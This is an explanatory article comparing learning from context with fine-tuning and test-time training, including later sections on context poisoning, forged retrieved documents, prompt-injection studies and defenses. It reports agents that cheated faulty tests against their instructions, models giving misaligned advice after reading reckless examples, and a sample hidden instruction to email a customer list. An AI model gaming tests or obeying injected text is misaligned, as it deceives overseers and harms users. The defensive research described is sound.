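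A reset limits forgetting to one document, but the model can still lose useful knowledge before the reset. To preserve what the model learned in training, Tandon and colleagues added a second small network, which never changes during use, to the layers that TTT-E2E updates. Resetting isn't always best. They cite work on a robot guided by video, which improved much more when its system kept the updates from one moment to the next. Keeping updates makes sense when each input continues the last one, but a support assistant that moves from one customer to another has good reason to reset.

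### Adapting to distribution shift

TTT has often been presented as a remedy for distribution shift, because the system trains on the input that differs from its training data. Sun and colleagues developed their image method for this purpose. According to Saka, a 2024 study of dynamic evaluation in language models found that the gains came mostly on text that differed from the training data.

The ARC results also support this, since each puzzle has its own rule and TTT more than doubled the score. But when Akyürek and colleagues submitted their best system to ARC's official evaluation on private puzzles, it scored 47.5%, compared with 61.9% on the public set. They suggest that the private puzzles may differ more from the training data. The public puzzles may also have been in the model's original training data, and the researchers had used 80 of them to choose some settings.

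The results of these language experiments don't include matched sets of familiar and shifted inputs, so they don't show whether TTT narrows the performance gap between the two. Saka's updates lowered the loss on old books and on court opinions by about the same percentage, which looks more like a general benefit than a gain in robustness. TTT also needs suitable material to train on. The shop's system could train on ten correctly labelled messages from a new country, but the text of a new customs rule would probably be more useful in the prompt.

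## Context and fine-tuning compared on the same data

Testing whether a model learns more from material in its context or from fine-tuning on it requires the same material, starting model, computing power and test questions for both methods. Many comparisons don't meet these conditions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies favouring fine-tuning used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples. Some studies favouring context stopped fine-tuning after one pass through the data, which is probably too little training.

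Computation is the hardest factor to equalize because fine-tuning requires most of it before the model is deployed, while a long context adds to the computation needed for every question. The two most careful comparisons therefore use the same data for both methods but don't equalize computation.

### Invented facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which it couldn't have learned in pretraining. They either put the facts in the model's context or fine-tuned it on them for 200 to 1,000 steps. They then measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

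| Test | What the model had read or trained on | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | A made-up name, followed by a description of the person | The name, given the description | Context almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense reversals | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | That glon are less dangerous than femp | Context ahead, by a smaller margin |
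| Syllogisms | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | That all troff are yomp | Context well ahead |
| Held-out categories | Only which larger category something belongs to | Everything that follows from this | Context barely ahead, both weak |

The held-out categories came from a larger test. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". From the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, a model could infer that gruds are rony. The model learned these facts from 2,200 short articles. Context also did better than fine-tuning on this test, for reversals, syllogisms and even rephrased facts.

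The data were not perfectly matched. Long contexts caused interference, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, relying on the overlap among many of them. Context therefore outperformed fine-tuning with less text. But the main results come from one model released in 2024, and with a smaller version of it, context did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

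### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues had earlier named the failure on reversals the "reversal curse": a model that trains on "A is B" often doesn't learn "B is A". The training loss suggests why. For the sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon", the last term of the loss is

−log p(glon | femp are more dangerous than)

Each training step on "femp are more dangerous than glon" makes "glon" more likely after the first five words. The loss for this sentence has no term for predicting "femp" from "glon", so the sentence doesn't train the model to complete "glon are less dangerous than". In the test, the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Simple association might even favour the second, which is false, because it repeats more of the trained words.

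If the original sentence is in the context, attention can connect "glon" in the question with "glon" in the fact. The model has already learned how "more" and "less" are related, so it only has to apply that relationship to the sentence. *Latent learning* (2025) describes the reversed fact as latent in the training data and usable once a system retrieves the original text into the context.

If the shop trains its assistant on the sentence "The Kestrel kettle replaced the K-20", the assistant might be able to name what the Kestrel replaced, but not the kettle that replaced the K-20.

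The near-zero score on celebrities is well below the 25% expected from guessing, since each question offered four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, and the correct names never had. Its score therefore reflects a strong bias towards certain names as well as a failure to infer the reversed relation. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals in the larger test, perhaps because related facts helped the model answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings may help a model connect eagles with birds.

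### Training on inferences made in context

Lampinen and colleagues then used context to improve fine-tuning. They put the facts in a model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. For example, "Glon are less dangerous than femp" became a training sentence. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did almost as well as putting the facts in context on the celebrity reversals, and often did better on the other tests. The weights can evidently store a reversed fact, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't derive it from the original.

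Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences helped further, possibly because a model learns little from predicting a fact that the previous sentence has already revealed.

The approach worked less well for procedures. In one test, the model had to learn an invented operation on formulas, under which 35ˣ · sin x becomes sin x · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep x. Context did better with few examples, but its score hardly changed with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Fine-tuning on eight examples improved when a program added a description of each formula's type, but not when a language model wrote the descriptions.

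*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reported similar gains from a related method applied to real events. It used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B had not seen in training. In this method, a form of context distillation, one copy of the model is given the relevant material. A second copy writes answers without it and learns to match the first copy's predictions on those answers.

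| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct article in the context | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. Ordinary question-and-answer training scored 20 points lower than giving the model the article to read, and self-distillation nearly closed that gap. The researchers always supplied the right article for the context method, an advantage that a real retrieval system would lack.

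### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues got a result more favourable to fine-tuning. They taught 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, artificial languages defined by simple grammars. In one language, a block of digits can be "65" or "645", then "987" or "87", then "31" or "123", so "658731" is a valid block. Other rules put the parts in different orders and combine five or eight blocks into a string. The models saw only valid strings, with no instructions.

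Fine-tuning and context both change the probability of every string, so comparing the probabilities directly could be misleading. The researchers instead tested whether each model could tell valid strings from strings with one small error. Their score is the chance that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5.

With enough training examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Results from context varied much more. With up to 32 examples, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. When both methods had the same examples, fine-tuning was usually better, and its advantage tended to grow with more data. A few models, including Mistral-7B, did nearly as well with context alone.

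Ghosh and colleagues put up to 1,536 example strings, or about 77,000 tokens, in the context. They found that as they added more, models with long context windows stopped improving and then got slightly worse.

The generalization tests used languages in which one to five of the grammar's rules had been changed, for instance by replacing "123" with "132". Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

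### Why the results differ

Generalization means different things in these studies. In the tests of Lampinen and colleagues, the right answer follows from the material. In the altered grammars, the examples give no indication that "123" has become "132", so a model that had learned the original language perfectly would mark the new string as an error. Equal scores on those strings are therefore little evidence of which method is better at drawing inferences.

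The tasks also suit different methods. An artificial language repeats one pattern in hundreds of examples, which gives the model plenty of practice during fine-tuning, while a reversal requires it to use a single fact in a new way. If the shop has thousands of correctly labelled messages, fine-tuning may be the better way to teach the model to sort messages. A policy that the assistant must apply to unforeseen questions belongs in the context.

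The studies do agree that unfamiliar words make learning from context harder. Ghosh and colleagues got their worst results from context with a language built from tokens that rarely appear in training data, and fine-tuning did much better on it. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the score from context also fell considerably.

The two methods' equal performance outside the training distribution may not extend to ordinary language. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better on both familiar and new kinds of text. But some models may have seen MNLI during their original training, which makes this result harder to interpret.

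### Agents learning from their own work

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared adapting a model through its context with adapting its weights, using more realistic tasks. Qwen3.5-9B worked through a series of tasks in four environments. After each task, the system could keep records of earlier attempts in the context, train a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning (GRPO), or do both. The evaluation counted only attempts made before any adaptation to the current task, so gains had to come from earlier tasks.

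| Environment | No adaptation | GRPO | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a code library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

The context results use the best of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep. This rule kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them once the space was full. Each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks, which is little training data for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning matched context only on the database queries, which had the most tasks.

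Records of earlier attempts saved the agent from looking up the same information again, but they also led it to skip useful checks. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with such records in its context, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and finished without checking. With the records alone, 10 of its 16 attempts at this task succeeded. When the researchers added GRPO training, all 16 succeeded, and the agent inspected the result of its actions in 44% of attempts, up from 6%.

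Combining fine-tuning with context added only 2.2 points to the best context result and helped in about two thirds of the runs. The gain was larger, at 6.3 points, under a rule that also kept failed attempts. Self-distillation, a different way of updating the weights, lowered the average when used alone and gave mixed results when combined with context.

Weight updates and examples can also interfere with each other. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), updating the weights worked about as well as putting eight examples in the prompt. Adding one example to the updated model's prompt lowered its score by 5 to 18 points, because the updates had been fitted to prompts without examples.

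Other comparisons have mixed results. GEPA's revised prompts beat reinforcement learning on average, but Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an online test of instruction following in which weight updates beat context.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, since all its abilities depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average.

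Three of the models had learned to estimate a meal's nutrients from English descriptions. One of them replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. On average, the three models recognized 22.6% of off-topic requests as unrelated to food, compared with 98.8% for their parent models. When users described a meal in another language, the three models replied in that language 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the parent models.

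Fine-tuning often damages some abilities more than others. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material. After legal training, the largest Qwen model did slightly better on general knowledge and instruction following, but 16.4% worse on a measure of multilingual ability. Using LoRA adapters reduced the damage, but the models also learned less about law.

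Average scores can hide serious losses from fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning damaged at least one unrelated ability in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training task, although more results improved (55) than got worse (30). A Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on school mathematics. Part of such a drop may be due to format, as it was in Saka's tests.

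How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time, either on correct answers from a larger model or by GRPO. The table gives the change in percentage points on the trained task and the average change on other tasks:

| Trained task | Larger model's answers: trained task | Larger model's answers: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
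|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has just written. Chen and colleagues identified this as the main reason for the difference in forgetting. Removing other features of GRPO usually had little effect on forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

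Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general explanation. They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task away from its original ones. They measured this distance with the KL divergence, where p₀ is the original probability of an answer y and p is the new one:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log( p₀(y) / p(y) )

Suppose a model gives one correct wording of a reply 30% of the time, another correct wording 10%, and a wrong reply 60%. Reinforcement learning might change these figures to 67.5%, 22.5% and 10%, which keeps the correct wordings in the same 3:1 ratio. Training on examples that all use the rarer wording might change them to 2%, 88% and 10%. Both methods make the model right 90% of the time, but the KL divergence between the original and trained models is 0.75 with reinforcement learning and 1.67 with the examples.

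This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. However, Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their tests.

A context can't cause lasting forgetting, but it can interfere with other tasks while it is present. The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose, in which the parent reads the fine-tuned model's answer before writing its own, gives an idea of how much. Although the fine-tuned model's answers were often poor, the parent scored an average of only 2.2 points lower on general abilities than it did without them. It still recognized 98.0% of requests that had nothing to do with food.

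Parents that read the fine-tuned models' answers also gained most of the benefit of fine-tuning. On AIME 2024 problems, they scored 53.8%, compared with 11.3% for parents alone and 56.0% for the fine-tuned models. The method helped a stronger model from another company as well. After reading answers from a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights, Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated nutrients more accurately than either model did alone. The drawback is that every question requires running two models.

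### The case for retraining

Fine-tuning raised AIME scores from 11.3% to 56.0%, which is some of the best evidence for retraining. It also raised scores on programming problems from 20.1% to 55.5%. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the parent models could have learned as much from the same training material in a prompt, but skills like these seem to need a lot of practice. Working through a long problem involves many small decisions, and a short set of instructions can't easily cover them all.

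Some tasks that seem to need training can be handled with a tool or a written method instead. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning added 60.4 points on arithmetic puzzles. But on Game of 24, a similar puzzle, GPT-4o needed only a short program in its notes. A developer should therefore look for a tool or a written method before concluding that the weights have to change.

Training methods that rely on context are also limited by how well the model can already use it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak at learning from examples in its context. They also had difficulty using self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Such a large change in behaviour may require ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

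Large datasets are another reason to retrain. Thede and colleagues used 60,000 examples in one form of training. At 500 tokens each, these would total 30 million tokens, about thirty times what the largest context windows can hold. Retrieval could select a few relevant examples for each question, but the context would then lack any pattern that emerges only from thousands of examples.

A company may also want a model to follow some rules whatever the context contains, such as never giving out another customer's address. Long contexts and summaries can weaken or drop an instruction, while the weights influence every answer. Saka trained one rule into a model so strongly that the model became worse at following a different rule in the prompt. This side effect was harmful in that case, but it could be an advantage for a rule that must never change.

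Even so, training a rule into the weights doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and later training can weaken the rule. Thede and colleagues found that Llama models became about 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests after further training on legal material, using pairs of better and worse answers. A company that relies on a trained rule has to retest that rule every time it fine-tunes the model for something else.

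## When the context contains errors or hostile text

A frozen model that adapts readily to a real policy page can also adapt to a forged one. The model may detect an old date or an odd source, but it can check them using only its weights and the rest of the context.

The shop's assistant could go wrong in several ways. It might write in its notes that a delayed parcel is lost, then keep working on the refund. The search program might return a forged policy with a 90-day refund period. A product review might contain a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. Careless sample replies in the prompt may make the assistant careless too. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others. Checking the source of a policy page, for example, doesn't correct a mistake in the assistant's own notes.

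### Mistakes that a model keeps repeating

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. At one point, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent concluded several times that it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

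The mistake arose because the model had mixed up two versions of the game in training, but the software around the model could make such mistakes last. The software had the model summarize its actions every 100 turns, compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns and kept a list of goals in the context. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini looked for errors, but it read the same context, and the report names this second copy as one cause of such fixations. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases, in which false information spread through the goals and summaries and took a very long time to remove. Breunig, who cites the Tea as a favourite example, uses the term more broadly for anything in the context that shouldn't be there and that the model can't get past.

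An error is much harder to remove when the context contains several copies of it. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 20% chance of dropping a false goal. If the goal appears only in the summary, it has about an even chance of being gone after three rewrites. If it also appears in the goal list and the reviewer's comments, and any remaining copy restores the others, it disappears only when all three drop it in the same round. That has a 0.8% chance of happening in each round, so the error has about an even chance of lasting 86 rounds.

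In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The agent then avoided several errors from other versions, but the prompt may have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. The report doesn't measure how often such fixations occur, and newer models may be less prone to them. For the shop, a reviewer that reads the carrier's tracking data is more likely to find the "lost" parcel than one that rereads the assistant's notes.

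### False documents

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how errors in a document collection affect a model's accuracy. They turned exam questions from MMLU into short reference articles, had a model write corrupted versions, and controlled which versions five models could retrieve. A model with 8 billion weights scored 42.3% without retrieval and 98.6% with the correct articles, each of which contained the answer to its question. With articles that gave a plausible wrong answer instead, it scored 27%, close to guessing.

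When the articles contained a wrong answer, models got 25% to 72% of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly with accurate articles. Articles with wrong numbers that didn't change the answer, and articles full of filler, did much less harm. A model's score without retrieval did not predict how well it resisted false articles.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to security, because someone who wants a 90-day refund needs to falsify only the returns policy. On these figures, retrieval would raise the 8-billion-weight model's average accuracy until 79% of the questions came with false articles, assuming each question's articles were either all correct or all false.

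*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested how a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions when names, numbers or negations were altered in one, two or all three of the passages supplied with each question. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these failures were refusals. With three altered passages, the model declined to answer 62.9% of the time and repeated a false detail 15.2% of the time.

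The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the model followed this instruction every time. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, but declined to answer any when the passages were irrelevant. Such an instruction keeps the assistant from giving its old 30-day answer, but it also stops the model from using what it learned in training to reject a false document. The test used only 37 different questions, all about well-known subjects, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

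A false entry in an assistant's memory can do more damage than a false document, because the assistant reads its memory for every task. ACE performed well despite occasional harmful lessons, but it had correct answers to learn from.

### Harmless documents and refusals

Retrieved text can also weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody has tampered with it. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without passages and 9.2% with them. Two other models checked the passages, and a passage counted as unsafe only if both flagged it. When all five passages counted as safe, Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9%. Passages that counted as safe also raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.3% to 0.7%.

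Sometimes the models used harmless information for harmful purposes, and sometimes they added knowledge that they withheld when asked directly. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarizing sources. One model, Gemma-7B, seemed to become safer with retrieval, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions, so it may simply have been bad at using the passages.

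To separate the possible causes of unsafe answers, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five small open models 346 harmful questions with no passages, with passages that included the harmful answer, with passages on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless passages. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the passages contained the answer. When the passages were only on the same topic, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly the same rate as without retrieval or less often, Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5-7B remained clearly less safe.

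Random passages produced the fewest unsafe answers, partly because the models replied that the information wasn't in the passages. So a longer context doesn't weaken refusals by itself. The earlier study may have overstated the effect of truly harmless text, since a passage can look safe to a judge and still help answer a harmful question. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026, but both suggest that developers should test a model's refusals with retrieval switched on.

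### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a product review. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data. The danger is greatest with agents, because they can send messages or make payments.

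In a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better against the same attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report a rate below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

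Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether new attacks could still succeed. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents shared up to 320 attempts, saw the result of each one and exchanged notes. The agents tried to make the target model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the test measured whether the model ignores outside instructions, not whether it recognizes dangerous ones. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed when the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

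| Target model | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These rates look far worse than the contest's because they count scenarios, not single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of 320 attempts succeeded. The attacker's ability also mattered. When the attacking agents used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 attempts.

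A real product may be safer than the table suggests. The researchers switched off Google's protections for its Gemini models, and a model might refuse a harmful action more readily than a harmless one. Outside attackers also may not see the result of each attempt.

### Demonstrations of unwanted behavior

Unlike wrong labels in demonstrations, which can mislead a model about one task, examples of bad behavior can affect its answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first observed it after fine-tuning, then found that examples in the context could also cause it.

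Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They presented the same text either as replies from an assistant or as documents to consult, then asked 64 other questions. Misaligned answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as an assistant's replies. When it appeared as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. On the 35 questions furthest from the subjects of the advice, the financial advice led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when presented as replies and 1.1% when presented as documents.

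One question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After reading the reckless advice as replies, the model recommended cutting off existing social support to force a quick adjustment. It suggested learning the language gradually and building a community when it had read the same advice as documents. Bad text in the context therefore led to bad advice only when the model treated the text as behavior to continue.

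The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, and the researchers found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Grok's answers also depended on the source of the financial advice. When prompted to continue in the same style, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time if the advice came from a tool. A developer who merges all the context into one block of text removes a distinction that some models use.

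Ordinary instructions can encourage bad behavior without any examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Luna solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to imitate. The teams' instructions included a line telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see, and the researchers found that this line explained the difference. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated.

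### Defenses placed in the context

Adding text to the context might also prevent these problems. Liu and colleagues added a system message, the developer's instruction at the start of the context, that labelled the reckless advice as untrusted evidence. Prompts that asked Gemini to imitate the advice produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time without the message, but none with it in four tests of 105 answers each. They did not try attacks designed to get around the label.

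Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to them. One defense marks trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses. A program that revised its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Labels can thus prevent accidents and stop known attacks, but they gave almost no protection against a persistent attacker.

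Examples of good behavior, such as an assistant refusing an improper request, might also help, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Liu and colleagues had Gemini retrieve from a collection that was half reckless and half sensible advice, then continue in the same style. In finance, only 26% of the retrieved items were reckless, but 18.8% of answers to relevant questions were unsafe. In sports, the figures were 46% and 54.5%. The sensible examples did not cancel out the reckless ones, although the experiment did not directly test demonstrations of refusal.

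Developers can instead filter the text before the model reads it. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that use a trained model to detect attacks. Their adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against one and more than 90% against the other three. The filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly found that a program for cleaning tool-call results failed noticeably only against attacks tailored to it.

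### Training a model to rank instructions

Another approach is to train the model to give some sources priority over others. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". In the version described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, system instructions from the model's provider come first, then those of the developer, the user and finally any text returned by tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from source i. Going down the ranking, the rule is

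Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply remains, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the shop's developer forbids refunds after 14 days. A customer's request for an answer in French doesn't conflict with that rule, so the assistant follows it. A hidden instruction in a review to refund a customer on day 20 does conflict with the rule, so the assistant ignores it.

Read literally, the rule allows the assistant to follow a hidden instruction that doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction, unless the developer has forbidden all unrequested actions. The harmless actions that Kurakin and colleagues used are close to this case. The hierarchy also ranks only instructions, not facts. An assistant could follow it perfectly and still accept a forged notice of a 90-day refund period, because the notice may contain no instruction.

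Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept writing new messages to make it fail. Across 16 tests, the share of replies that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Training also made written policies more effective. With a safety policy in its context, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of sensitive conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original. It was safer than the original even when both had the same policy. General quality fell slightly, and the model's replies won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

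The researchers also paid people to attack the models and revise their attempts. These attackers broke the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, the rate fell to 7.1%. An attacking model trained against the improved GPT-5-Mini gradually succeeded more often, so this protection is partial.

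The training method seems to affect how well a model resists attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks from 2% to 96% against a model fine-tuned on examples of attacks. They argue that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that the attacks must adapt during training, as they did for GPT-5-Mini. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

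Extra defenses in the prompt may add little once a model has this training. Repeating the important instructions made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of ability. In the trained version, such defenses brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of ability, and some made it less robust.

### Checks outside the model

A check in ordinary software doesn't depend on the model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model's context. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a program that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It probably succeeded where the other filters failed because its developers knew what the secrets were, while a filter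 for hostile text has to detect unfamiliar attacks.

Developers can apply the same idea to actions. The shop's payment software could reject any refund after day 14, or above the price paid, unless a colleague approves it. These limits would apply whether the assistant had read a forged policy, followed a hidden instruction or copied a mistake from its notes. But software can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly. It can't tell whether the assistant's advice on repairing a kettle comes from a forged manual, so the shop also has to control who can add documents to its collection.

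## Costs, and moving context into weights

Apart from the risk of tampering, context has a recurring cost because the model has to process it again for every question. Fine-tuning is mostly a one-time expense before deployment. Test-time training requires extra computation for each new input or document.

### Prompt caching

Providers of commercial models use prompt caching to charge less for repeated text. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same 10,000 tokens have the same KV cache for those tokens. The provider can compute that cache once, store it and reuse it for later requests.

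The saving applies only up to the first token that differs from the cached prompt, so the shop should put its fixed instructions first and the customer's question last. If every request starts with the customer's name, the provider can reuse almost nothing. Adding an item to the end of the notes leaves the earlier part of the cache valid, but after a change near the top, the provider must recompute everything that follows.

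Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of caching on ACE's long notes using GPT-5.1. During evaluation, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. This fits a 90% discount on cached tokens, since 0.918 × 0.9 = 0.826. Agents suit caching because they send the same notes at every step, about 15 times per task in the paper's cost analysis. An assistant that answers each customer in a single call may save less, especially if the provider deletes the cache between customers.

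The 82.6% saving is relative to ACE's bill without caching. Over 160 tasks, the agent read 58.6 million tokens with ACE's notes and 27.0 million with GEPA's shorter instructions. Caching would make GEPA's instructions cheaper too, so the saving doesn't show that long notes are as cheap as short instructions.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Suppose the shop's assistant reads a playbook of 10,000 tokens with every query, and that fine-tuning would make the playbook unnecessary. Let F be the cost of fine-tuning, n the number of tokens it removes from each query, p the price per token and s the share of the input bill that caching saves. Fine-tuning pays for itself after N queries, where

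N = F / (n × p × (1 − s))

At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the playbook costs $0.01 per query. If fine-tuning costs $200, the shop recovers the money after 20,000 queries. With ACE's saving of 82.6%, the playbook costs $0.00174 per query, and the shop needs about 115,000 queries to recover the money.

This calculation leaves out several costs that could easily reverse the result. At 1,000 queries a day, the shop needs almost four months to reach 115,000 queries, so it won't recover its $200 if a new policy forces it to retrain after two months. Serving a custom model may also cost more than using a shared one. With caching, dropping the playbook saves $1.74 a day, so fine-tuning will never pay for itself if the extra hosting costs more than that.

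Someone also has to prepare the training data and test the new model, including for abilities it may have lost. Building a playbook costs money too. One pass through ACE's practice tasks used 39.3 million input tokens, or about $39 at the same price, while GEPA used 204.1 million.

Small differences in quality can outweigh all of this. If the fine-tuned model mishandles one more refund in every thousand queries, and each mistake costs the shop $10, that adds $0.01 per query, nearly six times what the shop saves by dropping a cached playbook. A long context also slows replies. Caching removes most of the wait before a reply starts, but each token still takes longer to generate.

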